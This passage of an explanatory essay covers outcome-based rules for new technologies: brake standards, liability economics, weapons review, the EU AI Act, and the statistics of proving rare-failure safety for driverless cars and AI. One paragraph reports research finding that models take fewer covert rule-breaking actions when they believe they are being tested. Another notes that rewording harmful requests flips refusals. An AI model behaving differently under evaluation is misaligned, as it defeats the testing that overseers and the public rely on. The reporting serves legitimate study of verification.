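# Outcome-Based Rules for New Technologies: When They Constrain Builders Without Prescribed Checks

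## What is an outcome rule, and what would it mean for one to constrain a builder?

An outcome rule is a legal rule that specifies the result a product must achieve without prescribing how its maker achieves it or how anyone checks it. "Cars must be safe" is an outcome rule, and so is the principle that an army may use a weapon only in lawful ways. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2003) traces the form to the Code of Hammurabi, which required the builder of a house to "make the walls solid" and the builder of a ship to "make it tight". Modern regulators usually call such rules performance standards, and a 1993 American executive order directs federal agencies to prefer them wherever feasible.

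Outcome rules are attractive for new technologies because a legislature can require a self-driving car or an AI model to be safe long before anyone has agreed on how to test it. It is much less clear whether the requirement then changes what companies and armies build. A builder is whoever designs a system and decides to release it, such as a manufacturer, an AI developer or a state's weapons programme. It may respond to the rule by testing more rigorously and redesigning the system, or it may declare its existing plans safe and carry on.

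### Four rules for one car

Suppose a government worries about car brakes. It could enact any of these:

- *The car must be safe.* This is an outcome rule in its barest form.
- *The car must stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres on a track of stated friction.* This is an outcome rule too, but it comes with a verification procedure, meaning a stated method for finding out whether a product complies: what to test, how, who does it, and what counts as passing.
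- *The car must have a brake that the driver works by foot.* This is a design rule, since it dictates a part.
- *The manufacturer must analyse its braking risks, write a plan for managing them, and follow the plan.* This is a management-based rule. The firm decides most of what goes into the plan.

Real law mixes them. The American rule on car brakes, eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, gives its purpose as "safe braking performance under normal and emergency driving conditions". It then requires a foot control, and it also sets the 70-metre limit. The test behind that limit leaves little to the imagination. The tester first wears in the brakes with 200 stops from 80 km/h. The track must have a peak friction coefficient of 1.02 and a slope of at most 1% along the direction of travel, the wind may not exceed 5 metres per second, and the force on the pedal may not exceed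 500 newtons. The car then makes six stops and passes if at least one of them falls within the limit. For a lower test speed the limit is

$$S \le 0.10V + 0.0060V^2,$$

with $S$ in metres and $V$ in km/h. At 100 km/h the formula gives 10 + 60 = 70 metres, which amounts to 0.36 seconds of travel at full speed followed by steady braking at about 6.4 metres per second squared. A hostile competitor and the manufacturer's own engineers, given the same car and track, ought to reach the same verdict.

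Management-based rules also apply to cars. UN News (2026) reported that new United Nations rules for automated driving require manufacturers to run audited safety management systems throughout a driving system's life. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by when they intervene: management-based rules when a firm plans, design rules when it acts, and outcome rules when its products affect the world. Some laws require only planning, as in Massachusetts, where heavy users of toxic chemicals must write plans for reducing that use but do not have to carry them out.

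The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* classifies rules more finely, by whether they command a means or an end and whether they target one contributor to the problem (micro) or the whole problem (macro). The foot pedal is a micro-means rule and the braking plan a macro-means rule. Of the two outcome rules, the stopping distance is a micro-end and "must be safe" is a macro-end, a category that Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, labels "general duty/liability". Much of the praise for outcome rules concerns micro-end rules, although much of the law on new technologies consists of macro-end rules.

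### How much of the check is in the rule

Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead describe the same difference as one between tight and loose specification. In their railway example, a tight rule requires plants to stay at least three feet from the track, while a loose one requires that they not become a fire hazard or block the view. An inspector can check the distance with a tape measure, but the loose rule needs judgement, and the inspector and the railway may judge differently. A rule also leaves less discretion the further its required outcome is from the final goal. A duty to prevent injuries in air crashes leaves an aircraft maker enormous discretion, while a duty to fit engines strong enough to climb quickly leaves much less. At the extreme, an outcome rule becomes a design rule because only one machine can meet it.

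In June 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), proposed dropping a design rule while keeping a tight outcome rule. Cars that no human will ever drive would no longer need a brake pedal, but according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, they would still have to meet the existing stopping distances. The outcome rule would still need revising, because the standard measures stopping distance from the moment force is applied to the brake control, and in a car without a pedal no driver applies that force. Ganesh Shete, a compliance specialist writing in Automotive Testing Technology International, notes that the industry has no agreed electronic equivalent of a panic stop and that the agency would rely on each manufacturer's own specification.

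Shete also identifies the larger gap. The test shows that the car can stop on command, but not that the software will give the command in time, which is most of what a pedestrian means by a safe self-driving car. NHTSA is still developing requirements for behaviour in real traffic. In the meantime, it relies on its general power to investigate defects and oversee recalls.

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the United Nations draft of January 2026 required automated driving to be free from unreasonable safety risk and at least as good as "a competent and careful human driver". This gives a standard of comparison but no pass mark. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the drafts rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on safety management, monitoring of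 cars in service and the safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for its use.

An outcome rule that sets a numerical limit and a test for it comes close to specifying its own check. Builders can still cheat, as Volkswagen did for seven years with American emissions limits, but the test they are cheating on is known. If a rule only requires a product to be "safe" or "lawful", someone has to devise a check, and that is usually the builder unless the law gives the job to someone else. It is harder to tell whether these looser rules constrain builders.

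### What counts as constraint

A rule constrains a builder when it changes what the builder would otherwise make, test, delay or withhold. Evidence of constraint includes a redesigned brake, a launch delayed six months while engineers trace a fault, a car withdrawn from sale, and winter trials that the company had not planned before the rule came in. A compliance file, even a long one, is not evidence of constraint if lawyers assemble it after engineers have frozen the design.

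Compensating injured people is separate from constraining the builder. A carmaker whose brakes occasionally fail could pay every injured driver in full, add the expected payments to the price, and go on selling the same car. The law would have helped the injured drivers but left the design unchanged. In Steven Shavell's economic theory of liability, the prospect of paying may persuade the company to fix the brakes first, and the evidence of constraint would then be the improved brakes.

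It is harder to separate the effect of a rule from what a builder would have done anyway out of self-interest or fear for its reputation. Coglianese and Lazer use food processors as their example. A firm known for poisoning its customers will soon lose them, so it has reason to keep its plant clean whatever the law requires. They assume that private and public interests only partly overlap, and that regulation is needed where they don't. But an outside observer who sees a clean plant cannot tell whether the firm cleaned it because of the law or for its own reasons.

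Crediting the rule with a change therefore requires some idea of what would have happened without it. The evidence might be that a carmaker sells the better brake only in countries that have the rule, that a change came soon after the rule with no scandal or new technology to explain it, or that staff cited the rule as the reason in internal memos. Each kind of evidence can mislead. For instance, firms sometimes change early because they expect a rule. The strongest cases combine more than one kind.

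Firms do not always look for improvements that would pay for themselves, because looking costs money and may turn up nothing. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a rule can force a firm to look, and that the firm may then find changes it is glad to make. This case is borderline, since the firm adopts the changes out of self-interest, but it counts as constraint because the firm would never have found them without the rule.

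### Three places to look

Product liability is the oldest of the three bodies of law that offer evidence on loose outcome rules. It makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. The European Union's current version is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). According to the European Parliament's summary, a product is defective when it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or falls short of the safety that other law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances. The general test sets no measurable limit, such as a stopping distance, and a court usually applies it after somebody has been hurt.

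The second example is the legal review of weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, obliges a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to work out whether international law would forbid using it, either always or in some situations. The duty rests on international humanitarian law, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. Article 36 is a slightly imperfect example because it requires a review as well as presupposing an outcome. But it prescribes no method for the review, and the state that wants the weapon also judges it.

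The newest is the European Union's AI Act. Its Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products, to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale harms arising from these models' capabilities. The article also requires evaluation and adversarial testing of the model, so it shares a good deal with management-based rules, but it sets no level of risk at which mitigation is sufficient. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, explain that a fixed test is hard to write here because a general-purpose model has too many uses for one test to cover, whereas an AI-assisted brake can take the same test as any other brake.

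### The usual case for outcome rules

Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead describe a 2002 workshop where researchers and officials from a dozen American agencies discussed such rules. The participants' main argument for outcome rules was that a firm free to choose its method can choose the cheapest one that works. They also argued that outcome rules cope better with change, because they can accommodate new methods and new hazards, while a rule that specifies a technology becomes outdated along with it. Some participants added that a design rule can be a "fig leaf", since nobody may know how safe the prescribed design is, and that a debate about outcomes at least exposes that uncertainty.

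Another argument is that firms know better than regulators which processes in their own business will achieve a given goal. Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues make this argument in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards*, contrasting a limit on a car's emissions with an order to fit a particular catalytic converter. Coglianese and Lazer make a similar assumption but warn that knowing how to reduce a harm does not give a firm a motive to pay for reducing it or to tell the regulator what it knows.

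The loosest rules also avoid the blind spots that a test creates. Coglianese's essay *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (The Regulatory Review, 2017) describes how American regulators first tested airbags with dummies the size of an average man. Airbags that passed turned out to endanger children and smaller adults. A bare duty to make cars safe would have covered those passengers from the start, at least in principle.

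Several workshop participants thought outcome rules preferable to design rules in the vast majority of situations, but conceded that they had little evidence for this. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead then searched the literature, asked colleagues and wrote to an international mailing list of regulation specialists, but found no systematic study comparing outcome rules with the alternatives. Fourteen years later, Coglianese still called the supposed superiority of outcome rules "largely theoretical, even conjectural".

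Coglianese and Lazer argue that outcome rules generally cost less than design rules when the government can measure the outcome, but that this advantage shrinks as measurement becomes harder or more expensive. Workshop participants had the same worry about rare disasters, where regulators must rely on predictions because they cannot wait for the event. One participant feared "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets its own models as favorably as it can. A rule such as "must be safe" gives the builder the most freedom where the outcome is hardest to measure. Coglianese listed the drawbacks of this type of rule in 2019: the consequences arrive only after something has gone wrong, and the rule gives little direction to a firm that does not know what to do or has no incentive to find out.

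## Under what conditions should an outcome rule work on its own?

Economists have mostly studied bare outcome rules in the form of liability, where the law leaves testing to the builder and makes the builder pay if the product causes harm. They usually compare this with safety regulation, where an official checks for required precautions whether or not anyone has been harmed. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice between the two should depend on four considerations: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether the party causing harm could pay for it, whether that party might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The second and third determine how strongly liability motivates a builder to take care.

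### What a builder spends when it expects to pay

Suppose a builder spends $x$ on care, which here means testing. Let $p(x)$ be the chance that the product causes harm, which falls as testing increases. Let $h$ be the size of the harm, $q$ the chance that the builder has to answer for it, and $A$ the builder's assets. The builder then chooses the $x$ that minimises

$$x + q \cdot p(x) \cdot \min(h, A).$$

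In the model in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), society would prefer the builder to minimise $x + p(x)h$, where $x$ is spending on care, $p(x)$ is the probability of harm at that level of spending, and $h$ is the size of the harm. The builder faces the same sum only if it is certain to be held liable and can pay for all of the harm. If the harm exceeds the builder's assets, the builder is liable in practice only for what it has, because a court cannot collect more.

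Suppose a hypothetical product could cause 1 billion in damage. Without testing, the chance of this is 3%. Spending 2 million on tests lowers it to 1%, and spending 10 million lowers it to 0.1%. The table shows the expected total cost, in millions, to three builders.

| Spending on tests | Chance of harm | Solvent, always answers for harm | Solvent, answers for half of harms | Always answers for harm, assets of 80 million |
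|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 30 | 15 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1% | 12 | 7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11 | 10.5 | 10.08 |

The first builder spends 10 million, since the last 8 million of testing reduces its expected damages by 9 million. If investigators trace only half of all harms to their source, the same 8 million saves a builder 4.5 million, so it spends only 2 million. The third builder is certain to be held liable for any harm, but it can lose at most 80 million. Spending 2 million on testing would save it only 1.6 million, so it spends nothing.

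The total cost to society, including the tests and the full expected harm, is 11 million with the first builder, 12 million with the second and 30 million with the third. So in this example, weak tracing adds 1 million to the cost and thin assets add 19 million.

The builder's choice depends on its exposure, $q \cdot \min(h, A)$. It does no testing if its exposure is below 100 million, spends 2 million on testing between 100 million and about 889 million, and spends the full 10 million only above that. A solvent builder therefore still does some testing even if it answers for only one harm in nine, but it drops the most expensive round once its chance of answering falls below 89%.

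### Raising the damages

A standard remedy for weak tracing is to multiply damages by $1/q$, where $q$ is the fraction of the harms it causes that a builder answers for. Shavell (2008) recommends this in *Liability for Accidents* for cases where injurers are hard to identify, as with pollution of uncertain origin. In the example, doubling damages to 2 billion restores the second builder's expected costs to 30, 12 and 11 million, so it again spends 10 million.

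The multiplier has no effect on the third builder, which loses 80 million whether the bill is 1 billion or 50 billion. It also works only on builders with more money than the harm they cause. If a company with exactly 1 billion in assets is held liable for only half the harms it causes, doubling the damages gives it no more reason to prevent them, because an ordinary judgment would already take everything it has.

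When a builder has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause, other remedies are needed. Shavell lists minimum asset requirements, criminal liability, safety regulation, and liability for a second party with some control over the first, such as a parent company. Insurance can also help if the insurer can see how careful the builder is. Suppose the law required the third builder to insure against the full 1 billion. An insurer that could observe the testing would charge a fair premium of 30 million with no tests, 10 million with the cheap tests and 1 million with the expensive ones, and the builder would choose the expensive ones. An insurer that could not observe the testing would have to charge the same premium in every case, which would leave the builder no reason to test. So the insurer needs a way to check the product, and for a new technology it may be no better at this than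 a regulator.

### Who knows more about the risk

The case for liability depends heavily on builders knowing their own risks better than the regulator does. In Shavell's 1983 model, each party knows how much harm it could do, while the regulator knows only how harm varies across the industry. The regulator therefore has to set one level of care for everyone, and its best choice is the level that suits the average risk. As a result, builders who pose more risk than average take too little care, and those who pose less take too much.

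Suppose the example includes a second product. The same tests reduce its chance of failure by the same amounts, but a failure would cost only 50 million. Ideally, its builder would do no testing, while the builder of the first product, whose failure would cost 1 billion, would spend 10 million. A regulator who cannot tell the two apart does best by requiring each to spend 2 million, which wastes 1 million per builder. Liability would lead both to do the right amount of testing if they could pay for any harm they caused and were certain to be held liable for it.

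But builders do not always know more than the regulator. In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the size of the harm that builders do not. A builder that underestimates the harm takes too little care even if it is rich and certain to pay. In the example, a solvent builder that wrongly believed the worst case was 80 million would behave like the builder with only 80 million in assets. This is a serious worry with new technologies, because their makers may never have seen a bad failure and would need very many trials to measure a rare one.

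Since liability and regulation each have a weakness, Shavell finds that combining them is often best. Requiring at least 2 million in testing would make the 80-million builder do some testing instead of none, cutting the total cost to society from 30 million to 12 million. The solvent builder would still spend 10 million because of its liability. In the model, liability alone is best only if a lawsuit is certain and every builder can pay for the worst harm it could do. If liability is very weak, adding it to regulation gains nothing.

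That result sets a high bar for relying on outcome rules alone, but it concerns the ideal amount of care. A rule that falls short of the ideal can still constrain builders. The builder that answers for half its harms still spends 2 million on tests that it would not have bought without liability. The model also overstates the benefit of regulation by assuming that every builder meets the required standard. Some don't, as Volkswagen's emissions cheating showed.

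### The cost of checking

Waiting for harm costs less to administer than checking in advance, at least when harm is rare. Shavell (2012) gives the example of restaurant sprinklers in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and lowers the long-term risk of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%, so it prevents $3,000 of expected harm. Checking whether a restaurant has sprinklers costs $500.

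A regulator that inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each. Under a negligence rule, injurers pay only if they took too little care, and a court checks only after a fire. A restaurant without sprinklers would face $4,000 in expected damages, so restaurants install them. Fires then occur at 1% of restaurants, which lowers the expected cost of checking to $5 per restaurant. Inspecting every restaurant is worthwhile only if a check costs less than $1,000, while the negligence rule is worthwhile for checks costing up to $100,000.

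Random inspections narrow the gap but don't close it. The regulator has to keep inspecting restaurants that comply, or the threat of inspection stops deterring violations, while a court has fewer cases to hear as more restaurants comply. Shavell concludes that courts can look much more closely than inspectors, and that an inquiry into a restaurant fire typically covers more than the fire code. This is an advantage for a complicated new product, because a court could spend months on the one system that failed, while no inspector could do that for every system on sale.

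The comparison assumes that courts make no mistakes, that injurers can pay, and that a check costs the same before and after an accident. But fires can destroy the evidence. Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that victims receive. He infers that if the system did not give injurers a reason to reduce risk, it would be better to abolish it and compensate victims through ordinary insurance.

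The economist Donald Wittman framed the choice in 1977 as one between monitoring inputs and monitoring outputs. Police can monitor drivers' speed, which is an input to accidents, or the state can wait for accidents and charge the drivers responsible. The better method depends largely on which is cheaper and more reliable to observe. Speed is easy to measure, but it is only one of many things that make driving dangerous. Crashes are easy to detect, although their causes may be unclear. Under this distinction, even a stopping-distance test monitors an input, because it measures how well the brakes work rather than the injuries they prevent.

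### Before or after the builder acts

A builder can plan around a stopping distance more easily than around a duty to be safe. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes these two kinds of requirement by when their content is set. A "rule" has its content before people act, while a "standard" gets much of its content afterwards, when a court or other adjudicator applies it to what they did. The 70-metre stopping limit and "must be safe" are both outcome rules, but in Kaplow's terms the limit is a rule and the duty is a standard.

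Rules generally cost more to create than standards, but standards cost more to use, both for the people deciding how to act and for the adjudicator who judges them later. People are also more likely to follow a rule when it costs them less to work out how it applies. This favours writing the check in advance when many builders face the same question for years, as carmakers do with brakes. The case for doing so is weaker when three companies are building systems they will replace within eighteen months.

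Kaplow distinguishes when a law's content is set from how detailed it is. A one-line speed limit and a 400-page safety code are both set in advance, and a court judging after the event can ask one crude question or examine thirty factors. A legislature that wants a detailed assessment of a new product can therefore leave the details to courts, but builders will then have to guess at them when they make their decisions.

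Builders who have to guess what a court would require may take too little care or too much. A builder may persuade itself that its existing tests would satisfy a court. But Shavell notes that errors in judging negligence can, under some assumptions, lead injurers to take excessive care, because a margin of safety protects them against a mistaken finding. An unclear outcome rule may therefore delay a good product as well as let through a bad one.

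### Choosing among outcome, design and management-based rules

Regulators who do not want to wait for harm must decide what to require. Coglianese and Lazer observe that any type of rule would work if finding and enforcing an effective one cost nothing, because a government could write an infinitely detailed design rule and update it every time the technology changed. The choice matters because information is expensive, and they base it on how cheaply the government can measure the result it cares about and how similar the regulated firms are, both to one another and over time.

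Outcome rules work better when the outcome, or a close proxy for it, is cheap to measure. Officials can calculate carbon dioxide emissions from inputs, for example, without putting a detector on every chimney. Design rules suit industries where firms do much the same thing with stable technology, since a method that works for one firm will work for the rest. When the outcome is hard to measure and the firms differ, Coglianese and Lazer see a strong theoretical case for management-based rules.

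Their example is microbial contamination of meat, which inspectors could not reliably detect by looking at and smelling carcasses. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring each plant to identify the points in its process where it could control a hazard, set its own limit at each one, and keep records showing that it stayed within those limits. Inspectors could review the plan and the records, and take their own samples.

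Many new technologies seem to resemble the meat plants, since their makers differ, their designs change quickly and their worst effects are hard to measure beforehand. These conditions seem to favour management-based rules over a bare outcome rule, though Coglianese and Lazer call the benefits of management-based rules here only potential, because firms may write plans that do not take the public's interests seriously or may not carry out their plans. Coglianese and Lazer are also asking what the government can measure before or during production, whereas liability can work even when a result is hard to predict, provided that people recognise the harm once it has happened.

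### Why a builder might write better checks than a regulator

The best argument for letting an outcome rule work on its own is that a builder that will pay for failure has a reason to invent its own checks. The solvent builder discussed earlier spends 10 million on tests. If its engineers devise a simulation that achieves the same 0.1% risk for 4 million, then under liability the builder adopts it and saves 6 million. If the law prescribes the 10 million test, the builder saves nothing unless it persuades the regulator to change the rule.

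Now suppose the engineers think of a further test, costing half a million, that would reduce the risk from 0.1% to 0.01%. It would save 0.9 million in expected damages, so the liable builder runs it. A builder that only has to pass the prescribed test doesn't have this financial reason to run another. The engineers know where they cut corners and which component they don't trust, and may know this years before a regulator could write a test for it. Liability also continues after the product goes on sale, which gives the builder a reason to keep looking for faults. Whether manufacturers behave this way is an empirical question.

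The argument is stronger under strict liability than under negligence. Under strict liability, a builder pays for all the harm it causes, however careful it was, so anything that reduces harm is worth considering. Under negligence, it can stop once it has taken the care a court would require. Shavell points out that courts may find it hard to include some behaviour, such as research and development, in that requirement. A court might find a builder negligent for skipping a well-known test, but would struggle to find it negligent for failing to invent a new one.

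The same difference also affects whether a builder releases a product. After 10 million of testing, the example product still carries 1 million of expected harm. If sales would bring in 10.5 million after all other costs, a strictly liable builder would lose half a million on average and so withholds the product. Under negligence, a careful builder owes nothing for the remaining harm and releases it.

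All of this assumes that builders pay when their technology fails. A builder that expects to avoid payment, or that could never pay, has much less reason to invent checks, though it is just as free to do so.

### Five conditions

Combining these arguments gives five conditions for an outcome rule to constrain a builder through fear of the consequences, though none of the works discussed above lists them in this form. The first four come from breaking $q$ into the steps between a harm and a judgment. The fifth comes from $\min(h, A)$, extended to penalties other than damages. The list does not cover builders that obey out of conscience or are careful because they want to keep their customers.

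Each step depends on the one before, so even small failure rates compound. If each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time, the builder answers for only about 41% of harms. The solvent builder in the example would keep spending 10 million only if each step succeeded about 97% of the time, but a 57% success rate would be enough to keep it spending 2 million. An outcome rule on its own is therefore likely to secure basic precautions fairly easily, but only rarely the last, expensive ones.

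1. *Someone notices the harm.* Builders should work harder to prevent a crash than a slow or scattered injury. If a product raises the rate of a common illness slightly, the victims may never learn that anything unusual happened to them, and the builder has little to fear from even a very severe law.

2. *Someone traces the harm to the builder.* Care should weaken where several companies contribute to one system, or where the accident destroys the evidence. A builder that controls the records may even prefer not to keep them. Multiplied damages can make up for poor tracing, but only if the builder has the money.

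3. *A standard of comparison exists.* A court that asks whether a product was safe enough has to compare it with something, such as a competitor's design or a careful human driver. Without an accepted comparison, builders should differ widely in what they do, with cautious ones delaying products and confident ones treating their existing tests as sufficient. The gap should narrow as courts decide cases, unless the technology changes faster than the cases arrive. Pure strict liability depends least on this condition, because the court needs only to establish the harm and its cause.

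4. *Someone is able and willing to judge.* Shavell describes a precaution that costs a hundredth of the harm it would certainly prevent. If the harm is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit, no victim sues and the builder does not bother with the precaution. The rule should also be weak where the judge cannot understand the system or depends on the builder for information, and weaker still where the builder judges itself.

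5. *The penalty reaches the builder and is large enough.* Small firms with dangerous products should respond least, and raising the damages should not change that. Large firms should respond more, unless the possible harm exceeds even their assets or an insurer pays without looking at how they test. Where the builder is a state, the penalty might be a cancelled programme or the loss of an ally's cooperation, and it has to matter more to the officials who approve the system than the advantage of having it.

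## Why is it harder to tell whether a new kind of system complies?

The hypothetical builder that spent 10 million on tests knew they would cut its chance of causing harm to 0.1%. A real builder, like anyone checking its claims, has to estimate such figures from trials. A few hundred trials are enough when failures are common, but when failures are rare, almost every trial ends without one, so it takes an enormous number of trials to learn much about the failures.

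### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. Its chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can rule out failure rates above 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above one in a million with the same confidence takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 4.7 million, and if two fail, to about 6.3 million.

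*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so a driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same fleet could show in two months that it injured people no more often than human drivers do, provided it injured nobody in that time.

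Safe cars would also usually fail the test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of passing, and one twice as safe would have only a 22% chance. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet must drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is 20% safer than people. To have the same chance of showing a 5% improvement, it must drive 215 billion miles, which would take their hundred cars nearly 10,000 years.

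The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. A shortage of miles driven delays the car if the law makes the builder show that it is safe enough, but protects the builder if a regulator or an injured person has to show that the car is too dangerous. A rule that only requires the car to be safe could put the burden on either side.

Aircraft software has to meet much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system whose chance of failing on a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. A system at that limit would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

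The two NASA researchers also examined a shortcut in which engineers fix each bug they find and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that testers can scientifically justify only fairly modest claims.

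People still fly on such software because aviation authorities also regulate how engineers write it. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) describes the main standard, DO-178, as requiring a fully traceable development process. Citing a 2011 paper, Levy and Perl add that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. That is good evidence for the process, but testing alone could not have confirmed the one-in-a-billion figure.

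Some software is much easier to test than a car or an aircraft. A company can ask a language model three million questions without waiting for years of use. But someone has to decide whether each answer was acceptable, and Butler and Finelli warned that judging a program's output often takes longer than producing it. Automated grading helps only to the extent that the grader is reliable. A grader that misses half of all failures doubles the bound to $6/n$.

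### What a new class of system adds

Kalra and Paddock could start from a known death rate because American officials had counted road deaths and miles driven for decades. Levy and Perl point out that AI is entering work such as emergency response and urgent medical triage, where no accident record exists from which to derive an acceptable failure rate.

Accident reports don't fill this gap unless somebody also measures how much the system is used. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculated 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles for self-driving cars, close to the American rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. But the figure is unreliable because the incidents came from several jurisdictions and included near misses and software anomalies, while the miles came only from California. It will be even harder to calculate a rate for a chatbot's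 bad advice, because chatbot use is harder to measure than miles driven.

Even with good records, it can be unclear what to compare the system with. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal American crashes, so a sober driver would be a much tougher benchmark. The United Nations draft's "competent and careful human driver" is tougher still, but Waymo, the American driverless-taxi company, notes that nobody knows how many miles unimpaired, attentive people drive, which makes their crash rate hard to calculate. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) explains why the choice matters. Letting imperfect cars onto the road might improve them sooner and save more lives overall, but a backlash against early crashes could stop the industry altogether.

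Language models are also hard to test because they have to respond to anything a person can type. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes to the form of a harmful request, but not its meaning, made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5–20% of the time. A tester who tries one wording therefore learns little about the others. Testing ten thousand close variants of one question also isn't equivalent to running ten thousand independent trials, because the same flaw may determine every result.

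Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured how much such variation matters on 544 questions that people find easy. They built the questions from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. These models would meet a "95% accuracy" rule on the first measure but not the second, so the rule would have to specify which measure applies.

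Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, when they believed they were being evaluated than when they did not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. More testing cannot fix this problem. Three million clean trials would still bound the failure rate under test, but the rate in use could be higher by an unknown amount. This can happen without any engineer intending it, so test results can mislead even an honest builder.

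Updates also make compliance harder to judge, because earlier trials tested software that customers no longer use. Some of the old evidence probably still applies, but with a neural network it is hard to say how much, since retraining to correct one error can change behaviour elsewhere. On the strictest view, the count of clean trials restarts at zero after each update. Kalra and Paddock's hundred cars would cover about 2.5 million miles in six weeks. A company that replaced its software every six weeks could never use test driving of the current version alone to rule out a death rate a hundred times the human rate.

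### A proposed pass mark for AI

Levy and Perl propose to address part of this by writing a failure rate into the rules. A public authority would set the highest acceptable rate, $\delta$, and the range of input variations over which the system has to meet it, $\varepsilon$. The builder would have to show statistically that its system's failure rate does not exceed $\delta$, and repeat the test after every material update. Both numbers would be public, so an outside laboratory could rerun the test without seeing the inside of the model.

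This would turn a duty to be safe into something closer to the 70-metre stopping distance. Levy and Perl stress that engineers cannot work out $\delta$ for themselves. They compare it to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in exchange for mobility. They say no major jurisdiction has yet set such a rate for AI.

Their worked example is the camera system in an automatic emergency brake. The authority divides the permitted risk among hazards such as glare, scratches on the lens and electronic noise, giving more weight to those drivers meet more often. The tester takes images in which the system correctly detects a pedestrian, alters each one at random within $\varepsilon$, and records the system's confidence in the leading wrong answer. The tester then fits a bell curve to those scores to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. Averaging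 these estimates across images, with a margin for sampling error, gives an upper bound on the failure rate.

The bell curve lets the method make claims beyond $3/n$ for each image and estimate the rate of failures too rare to show up in the sample. But the estimate depends on the curve having the right shape at its far edge, where the tester has little or no data. Levy and Perl include a check that the scores follow a normal distribution, sometimes after a mathematical transformation. When language models are tested with random typing errors, the scores often fail this check even after the transformation, and the formal guarantee then no longer holds.

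The method also makes strong assumptions about the inputs themselves:

- The sampled images have to represent what the camera will see on the road. An authority that left heavy snow out of $\varepsilon$ would get a certificate that was worthless in heavy snow.
- The variations are random, so the certificate does not cover somebody deliberately trying to fool the system. Levy and Perl also concede that random sampling might miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.
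- The starting images are ones that the system already classifies correctly. A pedestrian whom it misses in the unaltered picture would have to show up in some other test.

The braking example's target is also hard to verify because it borrows aviation's failure rate of one in a billion per hour. In one check on text with typing errors, the method estimated that a model would give a stable answer 94.44% of the time, when the true figure was 94.61%. That is close for a system that fails about one time in twenty, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as one in a billion. Levy and Perl calculate the margin for sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that holds for a distribution of any shape but requires large samples. Shrinking that margin to one in a billion, at 99% confidence, would take about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ images.

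So the proposal looks much more workable for a failure rate of one in a thousand than for one in a billion. Levy and Perl present the brake as a proof of concept and leave certifying a deployed system to future work. The first half of the scheme may be more useful than the second, because it would force someone with public authority to state how often a system may fail, instead of leaving that to the builder.

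### What driverless cars have shown since

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly while running a taxi service. That is enough to compare them with human drivers on every kind of crash except fatal ones, so assessing the more common kinds did not take the decades of test driving that Kalra and Paddock forecast.

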